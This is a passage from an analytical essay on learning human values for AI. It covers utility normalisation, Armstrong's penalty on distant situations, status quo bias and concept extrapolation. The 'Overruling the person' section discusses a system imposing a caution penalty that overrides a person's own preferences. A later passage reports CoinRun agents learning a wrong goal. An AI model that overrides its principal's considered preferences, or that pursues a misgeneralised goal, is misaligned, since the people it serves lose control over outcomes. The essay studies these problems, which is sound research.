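The pattern of answers lasted a long time, but the stakes were low and the results don't establish a common cause. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were less likely to minimise deaths consistently in the hypothetical problems, but more likely to minimise losses when the money was real.

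*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes the evidence on prediction as "rather mixed". It adds that many studies measured both the hypothetical response and the real behaviour only once. Noisy measurements weaken the observed association. If half the variation in each measure is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. The mouse experiment measured students' views with ten dilemmas but their behaviour with only one choice.

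All these experiments concern near hypotheticals. The participants knew what a shock, a meal or a dollar was, and the experimenters could stage the situation and see what people did. No one can do this for a policy that transforms the world, so the gap between 34% and 16% doesn't estimate the error in judgements about remote outcomes. Bostyn and colleagues speculate that people may misjudge hypothetical dilemmas because they have never experienced anything like them. If so, the error should grow as outcomes become less familiar. But they also speculate that people may give hypothetical answers that make them look good.

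### What far-fetched cases can isolate

Philosophers usually use far-fetched cases to separate considerations that occur together in ordinary life, not to predict behaviour. Lies, for example, tend to damage trust, so a person who avoids lying may care about honesty itself or only about trust. If she still thinks it wrong to tell a lie that nobody will ever discover and that will harm no one, she seems to value honesty for its own sake.

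The robot in Lavaland had a similar problem with its two matching sensors, and a question about a cell where the readings differed would have shown which sensor the designer cared about. Similarly, one answer about an undetectable lie can distinguish two candidate utility functions that agree about every lie a person has ever encountered. Bialek (2019) rejects the assumption that unrealistic scenarios teach us little.

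Armstrong describes a difficulty that comes with this advantage. People understand a concept through its connotations, the other things that usually accompany it. He asks whether a conscious plant would still be a plant in the sense we understand. A far-fetched case isolates one consideration by removing the connotations that gave the concept its meaning. The cases that would best distinguish two candidate utility functions may therefore be those in which people least understand the question.

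Sometimes the connotations can replace the concept. A preference for "natural" products has no clear meaning in a world where engineers design every organism, but "natural" also suggests healthy, traditional and non-polluting. Armstrong thinks these ideas extend better to unfamiliar worlds. A system that asked about each separately would get clearer answers, but would then have to determine how much each contributed to the original preference.

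People may also fail to accept the case as described. A philosopher can stipulate that nobody will discover a lie, but a listener who has seen many lies come out may still react to the risk. This happened in the experiments with human volunteers, which were meant to pose a choice between harming one person and letting two suffer. Some participants thought the two would suffer less because they had each other for company. Others didn't want to be responsible for who got hurt. If the experimenters had recorded only the button presses, they would have missed these reasons.

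Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticise research that infers people's reasoning from their choices in trolley problems. To classify everyone who diverts the trolley as a utilitarian, a researcher must assume that people use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same choice, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half the participants divert the trolley, that half may be utilitarians, or all the participants may be choosing at random. The objection resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since many combinations of values and reasoning lead to the same answer. Further questions can rule out some combinations, but only if the researcher assumes something about how people reason.

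An unfamiliar setting can also change the effect a researcher is trying to measure. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, examined an earlier finding that judgements in a standard trolley problem depend on the role of the person who acts. When they moved the same problem to a more familiar context, the effect reversed. A system that had learned the effect of roles from the trolley problem would have predicted the wrong direction for the familiar case.

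Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that answers vary in this way because people construct their preferences from their reasons and values when they need them, rather than consulting a stored list. A new situation can bring different reasons to mind, or force a person to weigh values she has never had to compare. Her answer about an undetectable lie would then be good evidence that honesty is among her reasons, but much poorer evidence of how much weight she gives it relative to everything else.

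Normalisation needs the second kind of information. Suppose a person is sure that the best policy under u is better than the worst, but her answers are consistent with a gap of anywhere from 10 to 100 ordinary improvements of a fixed size. The normaliser N(u) is then uncertain by a factor of ten, and so is r. In the four-policy example, the system chooses the compromise, B, only when r lies between 2/3 and 4/5, a range that spans only a factor of 1.2. Her answers could therefore support A, B or C.

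## Giving distant outcomes less weight

Under min-max normalisation, a doubtful judgement about a remote outcome can distort choices between familiar policies, because a mistake about the best or worst policy changes the weight of u in every choice. If a person doubles the distance between the extremes, every ordinary difference under u counts for half as much. The doubtful judgement would do little harm if it affected only decisions about remote outcomes.

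In the four-policy example, let d be the value of the hopeless policy D under u. When d is below 4, N(u) is 10 − d and r is (10 − d)/8. The system chooses C if r is above 4/5, which happens when d is below 3.6, and otherwise it chooses B. Other rules react to the same judgement at different points. These are the choices as d varies from 0 to 6:

| Rule | Chooses C | Chooses B | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
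| Min-max | d below 3.6 | d above 3.6 | Never |
| Mean-max | d below 1.2 | d from 1.2 to 4 | d above 4 |
| Variance | d below 3.9 | d above 3.9 | Never |
| Random-dictator | Never | Always | Never |

The system never chooses D under any of these rules, and random-dictator normalisation ignores it altogether.

### Less weight, or a penalty

Armstrong suggested two remedies in 2019. One is to give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because these situations are unfamiliar and the concepts people use to think about them may have broken down. Treating the preferences as more uncertain has much the same effect. Armstrong points out that the system makes this assumption, not the person, who may be entirely certain about what she would want in heaven or hell.

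Suppose the system moves each of the user's judgements about D halfway towards 7.33, the average value of the three serious policies under u. If she answers 0 one day and 4 the next, the system uses 3.67 and 5.67. Both are above 3.6, so under min-max it chooses B each time. If the system instead moves her answers halfway towards 2, it uses 1 and 3 and chooses C each time. Her change of mind no longer affects the choice in either case, but someone has to pick the value towards which the system moves her answers.

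Armstrong's other remedy is a default penalty. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, he proposes that the system should at first treat a situation as bad if the ideas surrounding a strong preference no longer fit together there. The penalty discourages the system from entering such situations, but it doesn't correct the scale and can make it worse. Suppose D is worth 4 under u, so the system chooses B. A penalty of 5 lowers D to −1 under u and −3 under v. The ranges become 11 and 13, r rises to about 0.85, and the system switches to C. A designer who uses both a penalty and min-max therefore has to compute the ranges before adding the penalty.

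### Willing slaves and worlds with lasers

Armstrong's main example is a race of beings who are born wanting to serve. We normally assume that slaves want to be free, so "willing" and "slave" seem to conflict. Our usual preference for freeing slaves no longer applies here, because there is no point in freeing someone who wants to stay. Other preferences remain, including our firm preference not to be slaves ourselves.

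His second example comes from the novelist Douglas Adams. An animal that wants to be eaten recommends its liver to a group of diners. One diner thinks it heartless to eat an animal that invites him to. Another replies that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

In both cases, Armstrong finds some immediate choices easy. If someone is going to eat one of two animals, there is no advantage in picking the unwilling one. He is much less sure whether, in the longer term, we should forcibly change these beings so that they lose their odd desires, or whether subtler manipulation to the same end would be any better. He thinks we can avoid these questions by not creating such beings. He prefers robots without consciousness to conscious willing slaves, and vat-grown meat to willing livestock.

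A commenter compared this with a wizard who brainwashes an existing person into becoming a willing slave. Most people would say it is right to restore the victim's desire for freedom. One reply was that restoring the victim partly satisfies his earlier preferences about his future self, whereas a newly created being had no earlier preferences. The commenter answered that people also have preferences about their descendants and other conscious beings, and asked why those should count for less. If they do count, the system could learn the objection to creating willing slaves as an ordinary preference, and may not need a special penalty in this case.

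Armstrong does not count a situation as distant just because its technology is strange. He regards ancient China as further from us morally than *Star Wars*. *Models of preferences in distant situations* uses the phrase "today's world - with lasers!" for a future that has spaceships and uploads (human minds running on computers) but the same morality as now, and does not recommend avoiding it. If uploads lost much of the original person, however, human flourishing might have ended entirely, so Armstrong would rather avoid such a world than work out which human preferences still apply in it.

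This distinction makes the penalty harder to implement. A program that measures how unusual a situation looks would penalise the lasers, but might not penalise an ordinary-looking farming village whose labourers are willing slaves. The system would need to detect when the ideas behind a preference no longer go together as they usually do, which requires some understanding of the preference.

### How large the penalty turns out to be

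*Toy model piece #3* tests the penalty in an extension of the smiling worlds. Each world has between 0 and 100 smiling people and contains either chocolate or art, so there are 202 worlds. If the AI does nothing, the world will contain art and 45 smiling people. Armstrong counts a world as close if it contains art and between 40 and 50 smiling people, so 11 worlds are close and 191 are distant.

The person's one ordinary preference is that, among the close worlds, more smiles are better. Its utility function assigns 2n − 90 to a close world with n people smiling and 0 to every distant world. The average over all the worlds is 0 and the maximum is 10, so mean-max normalisation divides by 10. The values of the close worlds then range from −1 to 1, and those of the distant worlds stay at 0. The five close worlds with fewer than 45 smiles therefore rank below all the distant ones, although the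 person has never compared close worlds with distant ones.

To correct this, Armstrong adds a second function that gives 1 to close worlds and −1 to distant ones. Its average is (11 − 191)/202 = −180/202, so its normaliser is

1 + 180/202 = 191/101, or about 1.89.

The gap of 2 between close and distant worlds shrinks to 202/191, or about 1.06. If we shift the function so that close worlds keep the value 1, distant worlds get 1 − 202/191 = −11/191, or about −0.06. The totals are:

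| World | Ordinary preference | Penalty function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art, 50 smiles | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Art, 45 smiles | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Art, 40 smiles | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any distant world | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Every close world now ranks above every distant one, but the worst close world is ahead by only 0.06. Giving the ordinary preference 6% more weight would erase that lead. The lead equals the number of close worlds divided by the number of distant ones, so it also depends on how many distant worlds the modeller lists. Listing twice as many would reduce it to 0.03.

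The penalty is small because of the normalisation rule. In *Toy model piece 2*, Armstrong says he chose this rule "somewhat arbitrarily". As in the original smiling worlds, mean-max favours functions that rule out only a few worlds, and the penalty rules out 191 of 202. To put every close world above the distant ones, the penalty must exceed half the difference between the best and worst close worlds. It equals 53% of that difference under mean-max and 100% under min-max. Under variance normalisation it is only 33%, so the close worlds with 40 and 41 smiles still rank below the distant ones.

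With only these two functions, the system would choose 50 smiles with or without the penalty. The penalty can change the choice when another preference favours a different world. Suppose a further preference of equal weight favours one particular chocolate world and is indifferent between all the others. Mean-max puts that world about 1.005 above the rest. Without the penalty, it beats 50 smiles by 1.005 to 1. With the penalty, it loses by about 0.95 to 2, and the system would choose it only if at least three such preferences favoured it. The penalty therefore gives some protection against mistaken judgements, but several in the same direction would overcome it.

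Armstrong concludes that a designer should set the penalty carefully, and perhaps normalise it by a different standard, because it is a tool of the method and not really one of the person's preferences. For example, the designer could compute the total for each world from the ordinary preferences, then set the penalty at a fixed multiple of the spread of those totals among close worlds. Adding more distant worlds to the list would then not change the size of the penalty. The designer would still have to choose the multiple. Armstrong wants other considerations to be able to outweigh the penalty, and a very large multiple would prevent this.

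Just over two weeks later, in *Toy model piece 5*, Armstrong wrote that his general method of normalising partial preferences over all worlds and adding them "fails". The method can score two options equally even when the only direct comparison between them favours one. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to D and B to E, and each preference adds half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser. A gets half a point. B loses half a point to A but gains half a point from each of D and E, so it also ends up with half a point. The person hasn't compared A with D or E, and the method treats the missing comparisons as indifference, which is also how the distant worlds got their middling score of 0.

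### Why a maximiser finds what people overrate

A commenter on *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* thought the penalty was "more of a theorem than an axiom". A system that is good at maximising will bring about whatever it has rated most highly. If it has greatly overrated one situation among many, it will seek out that situation, and the result may be terrible. Underrating a situation only makes it miss an opportunity, so it should guess low when in doubt. Armstrong promised to think about this, and four years later said he believed he agreed.

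For example, suppose a system compares a familiar policy, which it knows is worth 20, with 100 distant policies that are all worth 0. Its estimates for the distant policies have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the 100 will be about 25 on average. There is a 90% chance that at least one distant policy looks better than the familiar one, in which case the system chooses a policy worth 0 over one worth 20.

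The commenter added that the penalty is unnecessary if the system tracks its uncertainty instead of relying on a single estimate. Suppose its prior for the true values of distant policies has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Under Bayes' rule, it then keeps only 25/(25 + 100), or a fifth, of each estimate. An estimate of 25 becomes 5, and the system stays with the familiar policy.

This correction also raises low estimates, so −25 becomes −5. It therefore supports Armstrong's proposal to give extreme judgements less weight better than it supports a penalty. An error at the bottom affects the scale of a utility function as much as one at the top, since the range under min-max grows by 10 whether a person overrates the best policy by 10 or underrates the worst by 10. Guessing low is sensible when choosing between policies, but guessing low for the worst policy widens the range.

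The argument also assumes that a distant situation has a true value, which the estimate gets wrong. This is reasonable if the person would dislike the situation once she understood it. It is less clearly reasonable for a world of willing slaves, because her concepts may not determine how good that world is. If they don't, calling a high rating an overestimate means little, and a designer who still wants to avoid such worlds needs another reason.

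Engineers have used a similar precaution in robotics. *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-only Experience* (2022) trains a simulated robot arm on kitchen tasks, using a learned estimate of how valuable each situation is. These estimates were unreliable outside the data, and every method the paper compared performed poorly when the estimates were left unconstrained. The paper tests two corrections. One rewards the arm for staying in regions that the demonstrations covered. The other calculates value as 1 minus the length of a vector of learned features, which tends to give unfamiliar situations a low value because their features are roughly random. With either correction, the arm solved the task consistently.

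This is good evidence that errors about unfamiliar situations can ruin a maximiser's behaviour and that low default values help. But the demonstrations covered the region the arm needed, so it lost little by staying there. People deciding about the future can't be sure that the situations they know include the ones they need.

### The charge of status quo bias

Armstrong admits that the penalty adds "an explicit level of status quo bias" to a person's preferences, and thinks this is justified. He would rather be prudent when defining values and leave any recklessness to the stage of carrying them out.

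Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They cite a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Both groups chose from six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable power, 60.2% chose the combination they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's. In the group with unreliable power, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable supply.

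Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to people who think that changing some quantity would have bad consequences. We ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. If they say yes, they must explain why the present value is better than those on both sides of it. Few values of a quantity have that property, so without an explanation we should suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to people who oppose raising human intelligence but would not want to lower it either.

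The penalty produces this kind of pattern in Armstrong's toy model. Moving from 50 to 51 smiles lowers the total from 2 to −0.06, and moving from 40 to 39 lowers it from 0 to −0.06. The system therefore treats leaving the close region in either direction as bad. Armstrong would say this happens because the person has formed no view about outcomes outside that region, not because 50 smiles are ideal.

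Bostrom and Ord would not accept that as it stands, because they argue that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, each weighted by its probability. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or humour, so it could not have counted them among the benefits.

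The overrating argument partly answers this. It is consistent with unfamiliar worlds being as good as familiar ones on average, and implies only that the ones a maximiser selects will be worse than estimated. That is a reason to discount high estimates, but it does not support a penalty that also excludes unfamiliar worlds whose expected value remains high after the discount.

Bostrom and Ord's test is also weaker here than for intelligence. They note that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a value better than its neighbours. Distant situations involve large changes by definition. There may also be no single quantity to increase or decrease, since it is hard to say, for example, what the opposite of creating willing slaves would be.

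A commenter tried a version of the reversal test on Armstrong's example anyway, imagining that the beings already existed, or that we found a world where everyone was happier than we are but could not conceive of liberty. The commenter asked whether we should change them to be like us and, if not, whether we should change ourselves to be like them. The commenter found both questions ambiguous and accepted some status quo bias, but was still puzzled that the test seems to rule it out.

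Armstrong replied that we might prefer that such beings never come to exist, yet not want to change them if they did. Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, challenges this pair of preferences. They imagine a poison in the water supply that lowers intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy that makes up for the damage. When the poison later disappears, people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would want to prevent that by damaging people's brains, so Bostrom and Ord infer that the therapy would have been good even without the poison. Someone who would neither create willing servants nor change them afterwards also seems to favour whatever situation already exists. But the two choices differ in a relevant way, because once the servants exist, they have wishes of their own that count against changing them.

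Armstrong also said that he is trying to capture the values of a particular person at a particular time, so her present values have a special place. From her point of view, a change that replaced them would be a loss. The commenter worried that this would permit only Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and nobody worse off. Armstrong answered that the method fixes her values, not the state of the world. Once it has fixed them, the system may trade one against another and pursue overall gains.

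This is a fair defence of judging the future by a person's present values, but a weaker defence of the penalty, which applies where those values give little or no guidance. A person could keep all her values and be curious about strange worlds, and the system could still give those worlds less weight.

Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, and discusses a view on which it is reasonable to be biased towards valuable things that already exist. That view would support caution about replacing living people with imperfect uploads, but it gives less support to a penalty on adding something unfamiliar while leaving everything valuable in place. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of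 the status quo to meet its burden of proof.

### Overruling the person

The person may not herself give distant outcomes less weight. Armstrong concedes that imposing the penalty overrides her preferences to some extent, but stresses that it applies only initially and that other considerations can outweigh it. His example is sexuality, where assumptions that used to go together already no longer do. Many people would want the system to respect their considered view of such changes, and that view might be favourable. He expects that some future changes to human life would also worry him at first but seem fine after reflection.

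This reply works if the system can tell what the person would conclude after reflection. If it asks her now, she has to answer a one-step hypothetical about a world she barely understands. If it predicts her later view, it relies on the kind of judgement the penalty was meant to guard against. An early mistake in either direction could last a long time, because a system that avoids a situation keeps her from finding out that she would like it. The cautious robot in Lavaland had the same problem with its pot of gold.

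The penalty also doesn't help the system choose when every option is distant and loses the same amount, because the ranking stays the same. This could happen if technology or social change has already made the old concepts unreliable, so that even doing nothing leads to an unfamiliar outcome. The system then has to extend the person's values to new circumstances, however uncertain the result.

### Extending concepts to new circumstances

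Armstrong's later work concentrates on that task. In 2020 he began to use the term "model splintering" for cases where adopting a new model of the world makes an old concept invalid or ambiguous. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction that Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates this with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always followed. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths.

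Doctors have since moved to a definition based on the brain, and might have to change it again if someone learned to rebuild brains. Franklin and colleagues call this concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a value or a goal, they call it value extrapolation. They think every concept eventually splinters unless it can be defined exactly in mathematics.

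In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong says that an AI becomes more capable partly by changing its model of the world. If the model changes but the goals keep their original, naive definitions, he expects the result to "go hideously wrong". On this view, a system may enter a distant situation by learning to describe the world differently, even if nothing around it changes.

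This work also suggests a more selective kind of caution. Armstrong proposed that when there are several natural ways to extend a system's reward function, the system should become more conservative the more they differ, and could also ask people for guidance. For example, it would hesitate over a heart transplant, where the old and new definitions of death disagree, but would have no reason to hesitate over a fatal car crash, where they agree. A world with lasers would avoid the penalty if its rating were about the same under all reasonable extensions of people's values.

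The rival extensions are again candidate utility functions, so a system that weighs them must put them on a common scale. This is easier here because they start from the same concept and give the same results in familiar cases. If both definitions of death imply that preventing a fatal crash is good for the same reason, the system can give that outcome the same value under each. It then has a common unit that doesn't depend on the best or worst imaginable policy. The value that either extension assigns to a distant outcome may still be uncertain, but an error there no longer changes the weight of every ordinary choice.

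The extensions are hard to find because training usually produces only one of them. Franklin and colleagues give the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, and the agents had learned the simpler goal.

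*CoinRun* (2023) applies concept extrapolation to this problem with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. ACE belongs to a family of methods that train several models and then choose the most suitable one. A related method, DivDis, gives one network several outputs and trains them to make independent predictions on new, unlabelled data. One output might then follow the coin and another the right-hand wall. Such methods can reveal that a goal is ambiguous, but the new data doesn't show which goal the designers meant. Someone still has to choose, which is easy in CoinRun because people understand the game, but with willing slaves they may be as unsure as the system.

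The 2026 method of Liu, Sun and Zheng handles the problem without extending any concepts. In theory it avoids every situation that its reference policy never visits, so in effect it puts the same unlimited penalty on all unfamiliar situations, including both the lasers and the slaves. Armstrong makes his penalty finite so that a person's other preferences can outweigh it, which is why its size matters so much in the toy model.
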